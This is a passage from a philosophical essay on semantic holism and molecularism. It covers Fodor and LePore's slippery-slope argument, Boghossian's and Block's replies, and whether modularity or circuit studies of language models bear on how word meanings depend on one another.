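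This objection is not decisive, because an explanation of why she hides the biscuits can cite her belief without making it part of what she means by "sugar". Cases like Pierre's are harder for Bilgrami. If Pierre and a Londoner argue about whether Londres is London, what they agree on about Londres may be much the same as what they agree on about London. Limiting content to what they agree on could then remove the difference that made sense of Pierre's behaviour.

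Shared mistakes are also a problem for Bilgrami's account. Suppose two people wrongly believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane, and someone asks them to name a product that comes from only one type of plant. Because this belief is relevant and shared, it belongs to the local content of "sugar". The answer "sugar" then seems guaranteed to be true, although it is actually false. One could reply that whoever judges the answer creates a new context, in which it is false. But Bilgrami holds that local contents are psychologically real, and it is hard to see how they could be if they varied with the person judging.

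The encyclopedia also suggests a more modest use for context, which makes sameness of meaning a matter of degree. Someone who grew up in Omaha and someone who has never been there believe very different things about the city overall, but if they are discussing flights, the beliefs that matter are probably similar, even if they aren't identical.

### Drawing dependence as a graph

These positions are easier to compare on a graph. Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from "bachelor" to "unmarried" if nobody can grasp "bachelor" without grasping "unmarried". A cluster is a set of words in which the arrows lead from any word to any other. A word with no path back to itself is a cluster of one.

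- **Atomism:** there are no arrows.
- **Strict molecularism:** chains of arrows are short, and no chain leads back to where it started.
- **Local holism:** there are loops, but only inside small clusters.
- **Global holism:** one cluster contains every word.

Dummett's ordering of expressions counts as a local holism here because it includes groups of mutually dependent words. Bilgrami's view requires a new graph for each context. Each graph might be small and simple even if a graph of everything a person believes would be a single cluster.

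A word can depend on many others even if it belongs only to a small cluster. A word's reach is the number of other words it depends on, directly or indirectly. "Quark" has a long reach but doesn't belong to a large cluster. On Peacocke's view, as Rives presents it, theoretical concepts like this one ultimately depend on concepts such as "red", which people can apply without inferring anything. But nobody needs "quark" to understand "red", so the dependence runs only one way.

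A word's reach can grow quickly even if each word has only a few arrows. If every word required five others and the chains never overlapped, a word would reach 19,530 others in six steps. The encyclopedia's notes make a similar point about inferences: the whole vocabulary could still be connected even if only a limited set of inferences fixed each word's meaning. A molecularist therefore has to limit the length of the chains as well as the number of inferences per word.

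Cluster size can also change abruptly. If 1,000 clusters of three words each are arranged in a ring, with one arrow from each cluster to the next, all 3,000 words form a single cluster because the ring closes, and global holism is true of this language. If one of the arrows between clusters is removed, the largest cluster has only three words again, although some words still reach all the others. It would be odd if so much depended on one arrow, especially one that stood for a slight connection people could easily do without.

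### Six words and a cut-off

Common definitions of holism don't specify exactly how much dependence holism requires. PhilPapers' *Inferential theories of concepts* calls a theory holistic if it uses "many or all" of a concept's inferences, and Bilgrami describes holism as dependence on "most or all" of a person's other beliefs. It is natural to let the arrows come in degrees too. The strength of the arrow from "mass" to "force" could be the share of ordinary uses of "mass" that a speaker could no longer make if she lost "force".

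The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. Each row shows how strongly a word depends on the words at the top. "Mass" and "price" are weakly connected because shops sell some goods by the kilogram.

| | force | mass | acceleration | buy | sell | price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **force** | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **mass** | 0.8 | – | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **acceleration** | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
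| **buy** | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **sell** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | – | 0.8 |
| **price** | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – |

To find clusters, we have to choose a cut-off and ignore every arrow below it. A cut-off of 0.1 removes the arrows between "mass" and "price" and leaves two clusters of three words, as a local holist would expect. A cut-off of 0.04 keeps those arrows, so all six words form one cluster, as a global holist would expect. At 0.65, "acceleration" drops out of its cluster, and at 0.95 no arrows remain, as an atomist would expect. The same six words can illustrate three of the four positions, depending on the cut-off.

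A local holist needs a reason to choose a cut-off of 0.1 over 0.04. One reason might be the gap in the strengths, since any cut-off above 0.05 and up to 0.6 gives the same two clusters. But the example was built to have this gap. In a real vocabulary the strengths might vary smoothly, and then every cut-off would give different clusters. The numbers in the example are also open to dispute. Someone who thinks that people can understand acceleration from speed and time alone would replace both values of 0.6 with zero. With a cut-off of 0.1, the physics cluster would then shrink to "force" and "mass", though both would still depend on "acceleration".

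The other option is to use no cut-off. Block points out that there is no principled line between bald men and the rest, yet nobody concludes that everyone is bald. Similarly, the lack of a sharp boundary around the physics words doesn't show that they depend on everything. A graded local holist can describe the whole pattern of dependence. The strengths in the table add up to 9.4, of which 9.3, or about 99%, lies inside the two trios.

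If dependence comes in degrees, it can also weaken along a chain. If dependence is all or nothing, "buy" depends on "force" just as much as on "sell", because "buy" requires "price", "price" requires "mass" and "mass" requires "force". If strengths multiply along a chain, which is one simple assumption, "buy" depends on "force" with a strength of only 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.032. Block describes a similar problem with belief. Someone can be nearly certain of each of a hundred statements and still doubt that all of them are true. This looks like a contradiction if people must either believe or disbelieve each statement, but not if belief comes in degrees.

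A dependence of 0.032 is still not zero. If any change in one word's meaning changes the meanings of all the others, global holism is true by the usual definition, even if most of the changes are too small to notice. A graded local holist can accept this and disagree with the global holist only about how quickly dependence decreases outside a cluster.

But dependence has to fade fast enough to offset the number of words outside the cluster. In the table, "mass" depends on the other two physics words with a combined strength of 1.5. If it also depended on thirty outside words at 0.05 each, those would add another 1.5. The sums are rough, because losing "force" and losing "acceleration" might spoil some of the same uses of "mass". Still, in a vocabulary of many thousands of words, the weak links together could easily outweigh the strong ones, so a graded local holist has to show that the links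 between clusters are few as well as weak.

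## If some inferences fix a word's meaning, must all of them?

In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore argued that no position between atomism and global holism is stable. On their view, a philosopher who accepts that some inferences help fix a word's meaning has no good reason to exclude the others.

### Could a mind have only one thought?

Fodor and LePore begin with a question about properties in general, which is whether a single thing could have a given property all by itself. LePore (1996), in *Reflexions sobre l'holisme*, gives these definitions:

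- A property is atomic if it is possible for only one thing to have it. Being a rock is atomic, because there could be a world with a single rock in it.
- A property is anatomic if nothing can have it unless at least one other thing does. Being a sibling is anatomic.
- A property is holistic if nothing can have it unless many other things do. Being a number is holistic, because any world that contains one number contains many.

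For thought, the question is whether someone could believe one thing and nothing else. Fodor thinks so. LePore admits that this looks incredible, perhaps even on reflection. He imagines a mind whose only thought is that all French literary critics are holists. Surely anyone who thinks this must also know something about literature and France. The 1992 argument is meant to show that nobody can hold the molecularist's position, that a thought requires a few others, even though it looks much more reasonable than Fodor's.

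### The slippery slope

The argument has four premises:

1. Some of a word's inferences help to fix its meaning.
2. If some inferences do this and others don't, there must be a principled difference between them.
3. Only the analytic/synthetic distinction could provide that difference.
4. Quine showed that there is no analytic/synthetic distinction.

It follows that either all of a word's inferences help fix its meaning or none do. Holists accept premise 1 and conclude that all do, while Fodor and LePore reject it and conclude that none do. Fodor and LePore call the argument the best one for holism, though LePore says they had trouble finding a holist who had stated it.

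The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an analytic sentence, one true by meaning alone, and "Pediatricians are rich" as a synthetic one. If this distinction is sound, a molecularist can say that the inference from "pediatrician" to "doctor" is constitutive of the word's meaning and the inference to "rich" is not.

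Quine attacked the distinction in 1951 by asking what makes a sentence analytic. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic, which stays true whatever "man" and "married" mean. "No bachelor is married" turns into this truth if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", but this leaves us to explain what makes two expressions synonyms. One proposal is that they are synonyms if swapping them never turns a true sentence into a false one. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in meaning but apply to the same animals, so we can safely swap them in most sentences. Swapping them can make a sentence false if it contains "necessarily", because creatures with hearts necessarily have hearts but don't necessarily have kidneys. Quine objected that nobody can understand this "necessarily" without already understanding "analytic", so the explanation is circular.

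He also considered whether analytic sentences are the ones that no experience could count against. Since people can keep or give up any sentence by changing enough others, he thought this test doesn't pick out a special class either. Both objections target attempts to explain analyticity, but the slope argument depends on the further claim that nothing is analytic.

### Why Fodor and LePore choose "none"

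If constitutive inferences have to be analytic, and nothing is analytic, then a holist who counts every inference as constitutive has a bigger problem than a molecularist who counts only a few. Block notes in *Holism, Mental and Semantic* that the argument casts doubt on holism too. Taken at face value, premises 3 and 4 support atomism.

Fodor and LePore also think that holism would ruin psychology. If no two people ever share a belief, then a law such as "the belief that one is in immediate danger causes a release of adrenalin" has no single belief to be about. Block replies that holists can still have more general laws that don't mention any particular belief, such as that anyone who wants a goal and believes that some action is required for it will try to perform that action. Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) concedes that holism has the problems Fodor and LePore describe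 in principle, but argues that it can avoid them in practice. In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and LePore add that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts but its inferential role may not, since someone can infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" without inferring it from "brown" or "cow".

If inferences contribute nothing, something else has to give words their meanings. Fodor proposes that a mental symbol means *cow* if cows cause it and anything else that causes it, such as a horse on a dark night, would not do so unless cows did. LePore sees a difficulty with such theories. Whenever a rabbit is in front of someone, so are undetached parts of a rabbit, so causes alone may not settle whether "rabbit" means rabbits or rabbit parts. The most plausible solution is to consider which inferences people draw with the word. LePore says that this would replace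 atomism with some form of anatomism, and that Fodor himself later tried this solution.

### Some other belief, or a particular one?

A sibling needs another sibling, but not any particular one. Alice became a sibling when Ben was born, and she would have become one just the same if her parents had had Carol instead. LePore draws a similar distinction for beliefs:

- **Weak anatomism:** nobody can believe *p* without also believing something else.
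- **Strong anatomism:** there is a particular *q* that anyone who believes *p* must also believe.

With □ for "necessarily" and B for "the person believes", the two claims differ only in the order of their parts:

weak: □(B*p* → there is a *q* other than *p* such that B*q*)

strong: there is a *q* other than *p* such that □(B*p* → B*q*)

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cara all believe that cats are animals. Ann also believes that cats purr, Bob that they have claws, and Cara that they hunt mice, but the three share no other beliefs. This is consistent with weak anatomism but not with strong anatomism. Similarly, a committee may need five members present before it can vote, even though no particular member is essential. There is then no principled difference to find between essential members and the others.

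LePore grants that the slope argument requires strong anatomism, since the argument is about what separates the beliefs a person must have from those she needn't have. But the intuition that a one-thought mind is incredible supports only weak anatomism. To have a thought about French critics, a person has to know something about literature, but there may be no particular thing she has to know.

This is not much help to molecularists, who say that the same few inferences fix a word's meaning in every context. It is more useful to someone with a looser view, such as one that Block credits to David Lewis. Suppose three inferences are closely linked to "if". On Lewis's view, a speaker's word means *if* as long as most of them hold for it, so any two are enough. Two speakers could then disagree about one of the inferences and still mean the same thing. Block warns that more than one meaning might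 fit such a loose definition. The view also leaves open why these three inferences are on the list and others are not. Weak anatomism doesn't explain this, because it concerns what a person needs in order to have a belief, not what makes her belief the same as someone else's.

### Does the lack of a line mean the lack of a difference?

If "no principled difference" means that nobody can say exactly where the constitutive inferences stop, it doesn't follow that all inferences are constitutive, just as the lack of a sharp line between bald and not bald doesn't make everyone bald. Fodor and LePore recognize this, and describe slippery slope arguments as "notorious for leading from true premises to false conclusions".

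They say they mean the stronger claim that no expression is true or false solely because of what it means. LePore later suggested reading the argument this way: some inferences are constitutive; inferences do not differ in whether they are constitutive; therefore, all inferences are constitutive. This is valid, but a molecularist will immediately reject the second premise, because it already says that either all inferences are constitutive or none are. The argument's success therefore depends on whether Quine gives her a reason to accept that premise.

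LePore's restatement for beliefs has a stranger result. If there is no difference between what a person must believe to believe *p* and what she needn't believe, then anyone who believes one proposition believes every proposition, which LePore calls obviously false. A holist can avoid this result by considering only the beliefs a person actually has and concluding that she needs all of them to have any of them, but this restriction is an addition to the argument.

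Fodor and LePore object to avoiding the dispute by letting inferences be constitutive of a word's meaning to different degrees. They say that nobody has the slightest idea how to do this, and that the arguments against a principled notion of sameness of meaning work just as well against similarity of meaning. They don't defend the claim about similarity in the paper.

### Constitutive but not analytic

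The most damaging objection is to premise 3. Boghossian (1994), in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, argues that an inference can be constitutive without being analytic. Suppose that nobody can mean *red* by "red" unless she is prepared to infer "not blue" from it. She must then accept the inference in order to mean *red*, but it doesn't follow that the inference is valid, let alone valid because of its meaning.

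Eighteenth-century chemists wrongly thought that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Arguably, nobody could mean what they meant by "phlogiston" without being willing to infer "this is giving off phlogiston" from "this is burning". That inference would then be constitutive of the word's meaning, even though it leads from truths to falsehoods.

Boghossian points out that Quine himself accepted something similar about logic. Quine thought that if a foreigner seems to accept simple contradictions, we have mistranslated her, yet he denied that logic is true by virtue of meaning. His explanation was that the laws of logic are obvious, and that a translation is bad if it makes people deny the obvious. But this explanation may cover too many beliefs. It is obvious that elephants are bigger than ants, and we would also suspect a mistranslation if someone seemed to deny it. If every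 belief that obvious helps fix meaning, then what words mean depends on a great many beliefs about the world.

Premise 4 also has problems. Boghossian finds two accounts of Quine's achievement in the 1992 book. One is that there are no analytic truths at all. That would defeat molecularism if constitutive inferences had to be analytic, but it would also defeat Fodor and LePore, who believe that there are facts about what words mean. If there are such facts, there should also be facts about whether "vixen" and "female fox" mean the same. If the two terms do mean the same, the inference from "x is a vixen" to "x is a female fox" is analytic in the modest sense that it becomes logically valid when we replace one term with its synonym.

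On the other account, Quine showed only that we cannot identify analytic truths as the ones people know independently of experience. Boghossian replies that a molecularist can then look for some other way to identify them, and that Fodor and LePore give no argument that she will fail. LePore has since admitted that he and Fodor were unclear about this. His considered view is that Quine showed that nobody can explain analyticity, and therefore meaning, in terms of inference and belief. This would supply the missing argument, but it credits Quine with a much more general result, and LePore reports that commentators have complained that an argument for it is hard to find in Quine.

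Even a secure analytic/synthetic distinction might not be enough for molecularism. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, observes that there are too few analytic truths to tell many words apart. "Cats are grown-up kittens" looks analytic, but so does "Dogs are grown-up puppies", and both animals are living things. Nothing in these truths distinguishes cats from dogs except the words themselves.

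### Experts who disagree

Philosophers have become more optimistic about the distinction over the past few decades, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which lists Boghossian and Peacocke among those who have tried to develop a workable version. In later work, Boghossian gave up the claim that meaning alone can make a sentence true, but defended the idea that understanding a sentence can be enough to justify believing it. Peacocke adds a rule about reference to his account of concepts. Under this rule, a word like "and" stands for whatever makes valid the inferences that a thinker must find compelling. If he is right, constitutive inferences are valid after all, at least for words that succeed in expressing a concept.

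Timothy Williamson objects that people who understand a word can reject any inference that philosophers call constitutive. One of his cases is the rule for inferring B from A and "if A, then B". The logician Vann McGee doubted this rule because of examples like the American presidential election of 1980. The Republican Ronald Reagan was leading in the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was far behind. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win. It was also reasonable to believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But it was not reasonable to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson. McGee may be wrong about what the example shows, but he obviously understands "if".

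A defender of constitutive inferences can reply that McGee still accepts the rule in simple cases, and that understanding the word requires no more than this. Williamson answers by imagining experts who reject simpler rules for theoretical reasons but otherwise use the words as everyone else does. If such cases are possible, they refute strong anatomism about those words, but not weak anatomism. The experts seem to understand the words because so much of their other usage is normal, which is roughly what we would expect from Lewis's proposal.

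### Treating an inference as if it were analytic

Élisabeth Pacherie suggests that molecularists don't need inferences that really are analytic, only a cognitive system that treats some inferences as if they were. For example, a program might keep "bachelors are unmarried" in a fixed table and "bachelors are untidy" in a file that it updates as new evidence arrives. The program would treat the two sentences differently whether or not any sentence is true by meaning alone. Fodor and LePore write that nobody can explain meaning through the causal workings of a mind without a causal theory of analyticity, which they think nobody has. Pacherie's proposal looks like a first attempt at one, and in principle a researcher could check whether a brain or a language model also treats some inferences as fixed and others as open to revision.

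But a system can protect an inference for reasons unrelated to meaning. Someone with a phobia of cows may go on inferring "dangerous" from "cow" whatever evidence she sees. By Pacherie's test, that inference would help fix what she means by "cow", so she and a farmer would mean different things by the word. Pacherie could accept this. She could instead require that the protection have the right sort of cause, but then she would have to say which causes are the right ones.

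Louise Antony thinks that having a concept may require the ability to draw inferences even though inferences don't fix the concept's content. Democracies, for example, have no characteristic look or sound, so a creature could respond to them in particular only if it could reason from elections, laws and newspapers to conclusions about a government. The creature would need many other thoughts to do this, but "democracy" could still mean what it does because of its connection with democracies. An atomist about meaning can therefore explain why a mind with only one thought seems incredible. Dummett and Peacocke would reject Antony's separation of a concept's content from what it takes to grasp the concept, but the oddness of a one-thought mind is not an argument against that separation.

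### Devitt's criterion

Michael Devitt, who calls his version of molecularism localism, accepts the demand for a principled basis and tries to meet it. Yen (2017) explains in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration* that Devitt counts an inference as constitutive only if it helps determine what the word refers to. The link between "bachelor" and "unmarried" plausibly does this, unlike the link between "bachelor" and "frustrated". For some words, causal links to the world fix the reference without inference, so Devitt is close to atomism about those words. He also says that every theory of meaning needs such a criterion, because atomists and holists also have to explain why the things they count are relevant.

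Devitt defends localism partly by pointing to how people explain behaviour. We say that someone drank from a glass because she was thirsty and believed that water quenches thirst. The explanation works even though we don't know most of what she believes about water. Devitt takes this as evidence that people with different beliefs can share the meaning we ascribe to her. He thinks they would rarely share holistic meanings.

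Yen replies that a word's meaning can depend on many inferences and still stay the same when some of them change. By Newton's second law, force depends on mass, but a 2-kilogram mass accelerating at 6 metres per second squared requires the same force, 12 newtons, as a 3-kilogram mass accelerating at 4. Similarly, people might draw different inferences with "water" and still mean the same by it, even if all of those inferences help determine its meaning. For the same reason, Devitt cannot show that the link between "bachelor" and "frustrated" plays no part in fixing the meaning of "bachelor" just by noting that the word keeps its meaning when people stop making that link. He would have to show that it keeps its meaning while everything else stays the same, and Yen doubts that this is possible when inferences are so interconnected.

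This shows that holistic meanings can be shared, but not that people often share them. How often they do depends on how the inferences combine, which holists have not told us. Sharing will be common if they combine like marks in a school grade, where many different sets of marks earn a B, but a rare coincidence if they combine like an exact sum of thousands of terms. Yen agrees that Fodor and LePore have not proved that a principled distinction is impossible, but thinks that molecularists without one cannot explain why they don't go all the way to holism. Devitt can, although his answer relies on his theory that meaning is a way of referring.

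### Two boys and a word for a drink

In *An Argument for Holism*, Block (1995) argues for holism about narrow content without mentioning the analytic/synthetic distinction. Narrow content depends only on what is inside a person's head, so two people who are alike molecule for molecule have the same narrow contents even if their surroundings differ. Block argues that if narrow content exists, any substantial difference in the beliefs people express with a word makes a difference to the word's narrow content.

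His example is set in Ruritania, where "grug" means beer in one region and whiskey in the other. Bruce grows up in the beer region and Walter in the whiskey region. At the age of ten they are exact duplicates. All they know about grug is that it is a brownish liquid that adults drink at parties and before dinner, that shops sell it, and that it makes people act funny. By the age of twelve each boy has learned both dialects. Both know that the grug of the beer region is cheap and comes in small cans, and that the grug of the whiskey region is expensive and comes in litre bottles. They differ only over which of the two words is "ours". The argument then goes as follows:

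1. At ten, Bruce's "grug" and Walter's "grug" have the same narrow content, because the boys are duplicates.
2. At twelve, Bruce's own "grug" differs in narrow content from the foreign "grug" he has learned, just as "beer" and "whiskey" differ for most people.
3. At twelve, Bruce's foreign "grug" has the same narrow content as Walter's own "grug", because the boys believe the same things about that drink.
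4. So at twelve, Bruce's own "grug" and Walter's own "grug" differ in narrow content.
5. The boys' own words matched at ten and don't match at twelve, so at least one has changed. Since the two cases are alike, both have.

The boys' concepts changed because they learned about prices and packaging, which no molecularist would include in the meaning of a word for a drink. They learned nothing about brewing or distilling, so the case conflicts with Fodor's suggestion that people's narrow concepts change only when they learn what a thing really is.

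Most of the premises hold up. Step 1 assumes that a child who knows very little about grug still has a concept of it, just as people can want to avoid arthritis without knowing what it is. Step 3 ignores the difference between "ours" and "theirs", which can affect what the boys do. If someone invades the whiskey region, Walter will worry about his house and Bruce won't. Block plausibly attributes this difference to the word "our" rather than to "grug".

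Step 2 assumes much of what Block wants to prove if it relies on the principle that different beliefs make for different contents. He therefore defends it another way, by arguing that Bruce thinks of the two drinks as distinct and keeps separate mental files on them. Separate files are enough for a difference in content, even if they hold the same information. Block says that he once had two files labelled "panda", one for the great panda and one for the lesser panda, with nothing to tell them apart except a note in each that it was not about the other.

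But this makes it harder to combine the steps. A friend of Block's might have two panda files like his. If people's contents match whenever their beliefs do, each of the friend's files matches both of Block's, so Block's two files must match each other. Yet Block says they differ. One relation seems to compare words within a single mind and another to compare words across minds, in which case step 4 doesn't follow. Hartry Field rejects the argument at this point. Block disagrees with Field but allows for the possibility in his conclusion, which is that narrow content is holistic if there is only one kind, and that if there is more than one, holism may still be true but "it loses its sting".

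Block's holism is also narrower than global holism. He argues that new beliefs about grug change the meaning of "grug", but he doesn't argue that they change the meaning of "squirrel". The effect might spread to "can" or "whiskey", since some of the new beliefs are also about those things, but we can't tell from his argument how far it spreads. If the argument succeeds, it counts against molecularism. A graded local holist could accept it and say that the effect weakens with distance from "grug".

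### What the slope leaves standing

Fodor and LePore have not shown that a philosopher who says some inferences fix a word's meaning must say that all of them do. Their argument works only if the inferences that fix meaning are analytic, which Boghossian gives good reason to doubt. It also requires that no inferences are analytic, which they can hardly accept while believing in facts about meaning. They are right that molecularists need to explain which inferences fix meaning. Devitt has offered an explanation, and Boghossian admits that no proposal has yet succeeded.

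Rejecting both atomism and molecularism is not enough to establish global holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this rejection shows at most that the facts that determine words' meanings are interconnected. To conclude that a change in one word's meaning changes all the others, the argument also needs the claim that every change in those facts changes a meaning. The slope argument does not support this claim, so even in a thoroughly connected web of inferences, one word's meaning could change while most others stayed the same.

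## Does having separate modules amount to having separable meanings?

Cognitive modularity and molecularism are separate theses, and someone can accept either and reject the other. Cognitive modularity is the thesis that a mind or network contains specialised parts that work largely independently of one another, so it concerns how processing is divided. Molecularism concerns what fixes a word's meaning. Fodor, for example, made the idea of modules famous but rejected molecularism. We would confuse the two theses if we explained how a word's meaning could change while most others stayed the same by supposing that different parts of a mind or language model handle different groups of words.

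### Fodor's modules

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor lists nine marks of a module. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), a system needs most of them to an appreciable degree to count as a module, and some matter more than others. Modules work quickly and automatically, for example, which is why English speakers can't hear English as mere noise. Damage can also disable one module while leaving others intact, as when someone loses the ability to recognise faces but can still see.

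Two other marks of a module are easy to confuse with claims about meaning. A system is domain specific if it answers only a narrow range of questions, such as what colour something is or how the words of a sentence fit together. A system is informationally encapsulated if it can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind while it works. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because her visual system can't use her knowledge that they are equal. A chess program that could search the whole internet for its next move would be domain specific but not encapsulated. Fodor considered encapsulation more or less essential to a module.

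Critics doubt that perception and language are as encapsulated as Fodor thought. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "-eel", listeners fill in "wheel" if they hear that the "-eel" is on the axle and "peel" if they hear that it is on the orange. What they know about axles and oranges seems to affect what they hear. Peter Carruthers, who thinks the whole mind is modular, doesn't require modules to be strictly encapsulated and relies mainly on the idea that damage can disable one module without much effect on the rest.

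Carruthers's weaker notion of a module suits experiments on language models better than Fodor's. Ablating a part shows whether other abilities survive without it, but not what information the part could use. Every attention head and MLP block in a transformer reads from a residual stream that all earlier layers have written to, so there is little reason to expect strict encapsulation.

Fodor thought that only part of the mind was modular. He argued that the central systems, which settle what a person believes, can't be encapsulated, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. He wrote that, in principle, "our botany constrains our astronomy". Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate of the sun's age, for instance, seemed to leave too little time for evolution, so solar physics bore on biology. People also judge a hypothesis partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe,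 such as whether it makes the whole simpler. A system limited to its own store of information couldn't use evidence from other fields or judge a hypothesis by its fit with all of a person's beliefs.

Carruthers replies that a central system might be able to use some outside information but not all of it. According to the encyclopedia, this would make central systems modular only in a weaker sense than Fodor's. The encyclopedia also credits Samuels with a point that matters more for research on networks: a system with access to an entire database need not search all of it. Researchers might therefore find that a model used only a few of its parts to answer a question, even though it could have used any of the others.

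### Modular perception, holistic belief, atomistic meaning

Fodor held that perception is modular, but he was a holist about belief and an atomist about meaning. *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob 2020) traces the last two views to Quine. Fodor accepted Quine's view that evidence bears on beliefs collectively, so he restricted modules to peripheral systems such as perception. He also took Quine's attack on analyticity to show that no two concepts are connected in meaning. For example, he thought that someone could have the concept of two without the concept of a prime number, even though two is necessarily prime.

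Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech might ask a botanist about a tree in the park. Her belief that the tree is an elm then depends on her beliefs about the botanist's training and honesty. Fodor thinks none of these beliefs helps determine what she means by "elm". She is using the botanist as an instrument, much as astronomers use telescopes to find out about stars, and telescopes aren't part of what "star" means. So beliefs about any subject can support her conclusion even if the meaning of "elm" doesn't depend on any other word.

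Fodor may be wrong about any of this. Jacob, for example, argues that atomism prevents the content of people's beliefs from explaining what they do. But the three views are consistent. Holism about belief leads to holism about meaning only with a further premise, such as the positivists' claim that meaning is method of confirmation. Fodor thought it a mistake to draw conclusions about meaning from facts about how people know things.

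### Four imaginary programs

Simple programs show that modularity and molecularism are independent even if Fodor was wrong about people. Suppose that how a program uses a word determines what the word means in that program. Atomists wouldn't accept this, but molecularists and holists need to assume something like it.

A program could have one part for family words and another for money words. The family part has a few rules, such as one for inferring "brother of a parent" from "uncle", and can't look anything up in the money part. In this program, the processing is modular and the meanings are molecular.

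Suppose a program has a separate file for each of 10,000 words. The file for "Colosseum" contains 9,999 numbers, one for every other word, each giving the share of the program's training text in which the two words occur close together. To handle a word, the program uses only that word's file, so deleting the file for "squirrel" doesn't affect how well it handles "Colosseum". The program is therefore modular. But if a word's meaning is its whole pattern of occurrence, the program's meanings are holistic, because the meaning of "Colosseum" depends partly on where "squirrel" occurs.

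Molecular meanings don't require modules either. A program could treat all words the same way, looking each one up in a single list and applying at most three rules. If no chain of rules is longer than two steps, "bachelor" depends on "unmarried", "man" and very little else. The program could also encrypt the list so that damage to any piece makes all of it unreadable. Molecularism would then be true of the program's words, even though nobody could find a piece that serves "bachelor" but not "squirrel".

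A system can also have neither modules nor molecular meanings. A program might keep everything it accepts in one unsorted store and always draw the conclusion that best fits the whole store. A new sentence about koalas could then change what it infers from "bridge". A global holist would probably describe Fodor's central systems in much the same way.

A researcher needs two kinds of experiment to tell these programs apart. In the first, she damages a part and sees which abilities fail. In the second, she changes how the program uses one word, by giving it new rules or text in the normal way, and sees which other words it then uses differently.

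| Program | Damage to one part | A change in the use of one word |
|---|---|---|
| Family part and money part | One group of words fails | A few related words change |
| One file per word | One word fails | Nearly all words change slightly |
| Encrypted list of rules | Every word fails | A few related words change |
| One scrambled store | Every word fails | Any word may change |

In the program with one file per word, adding one page about squirrels changes nearly every number above zero, because each number is a share of the total text. Damaging the files would never reveal this. Ablation is a form of damage, so on its own it can make holistic meanings look separate and molecular meanings look entangled. Changing a word's use is more informative, though the researcher must still decide whether the program's meanings have changed or only its beliefs.

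### Four tests for evidence from a network

Evidence about a network's parts can still support local holism, provided that the parts carry the inferences in which a word takes part. Such evidence has to meet four tests:

- **Boundedness:** only a few parts matter for a given content.
- **Relatedness:** those parts stand for connected contents, as parts for "mass" and "force" would.
- **Specificity:** disturbing those parts spares other contents.
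- **Stability:** the same parts matter across contexts.

Failing a test doesn't show that local holism is false. The program with the encrypted list would fail the tests for boundedness and specificity, although the meaning of each of its words depends on only a few others.

The circuit that pythia-1b, a small open model, uses to match verbs to subjects, as in "the keys are", does well on boundedness. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that the circuit contains 18 neurons and one attention head, and is nearly as necessary and sufficient as the full set the search began with, which had about 6,000 times as many neurons. The circuit is incomplete, since another head and some neurons for prepositions also carry information about agreement. The search also left out the first MLP block at the subject's position, because ablating neurons there ruins the model's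 performance on every task. The circuit is therefore small only if we don't count the parts that the model needs for any task.

The number of parts also depends on the unit chosen. Arora and colleagues studied the same behaviour in a larger Llama model. Their circuits built from the numbers that MLP blocks output were about a hundred times larger than those built from the neurons inside the blocks.

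A circuit's small size isn't evidence of boundedness if the researcher chose that size. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) keep the 0.1% of neurons that matter most for each task. They get similar patterns with cut-offs from 0.05% to 5%, which suggests that the patterns don't depend on the exact cut-off but doesn't show that a task needs only 0.1% of the neurons. A circuit can also be too spread out to count as bounded. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features behind probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations. A small set of features tied to particular words drives the results for toxicity and sentiment, but the circuit for reasoning is much more spread out.

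Relatedness matters because a network with one isolated neuron per word could pass the other three tests, yet it would fit atomism better than local holism. Arora and colleagues provide evidence that passes the relatedness test. To name the capital of the state that contains a given city, their model first has to get from the city to the state. They found small sets of neurons for such steps and changed the model's answer by adjusting them. The contents are clearly connected, since one leads to the next by inference. But few molecularists would include the geographical fact that Dallas is in Texas in the meaning of "Dallas", so evidence can pass this test without showing that any inference is constitutive of meaning.

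In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, and examined the components that the tasks shared in one Llama model. Most were whole MLP blocks, and the few attention heads had general-purpose roles. These shared components matter to the model's answers, but they don't represent a group of related contents.

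The same study found a clear failure of specificity. Li and Subramani compared how far accuracy on a task fell when they ablated the task's own circuit with the average fall when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. When they used one of their two methods to find circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. Damaging the circuit for a task such as addition therefore did little harm specific to that task.

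Han and colleagues had more success with neurons. When they disrupted the neurons most important for one language task, accuracy on other language tasks fell by 20.4% on average, while accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by less than 0.5%. The effect is specific to language as a whole, which is much larger than a cluster such as "mass" and "force". A local holist needs the same result for small groups of words, so that disrupting "mass" would affect "force" but not "price".

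### Stability, and who needs it

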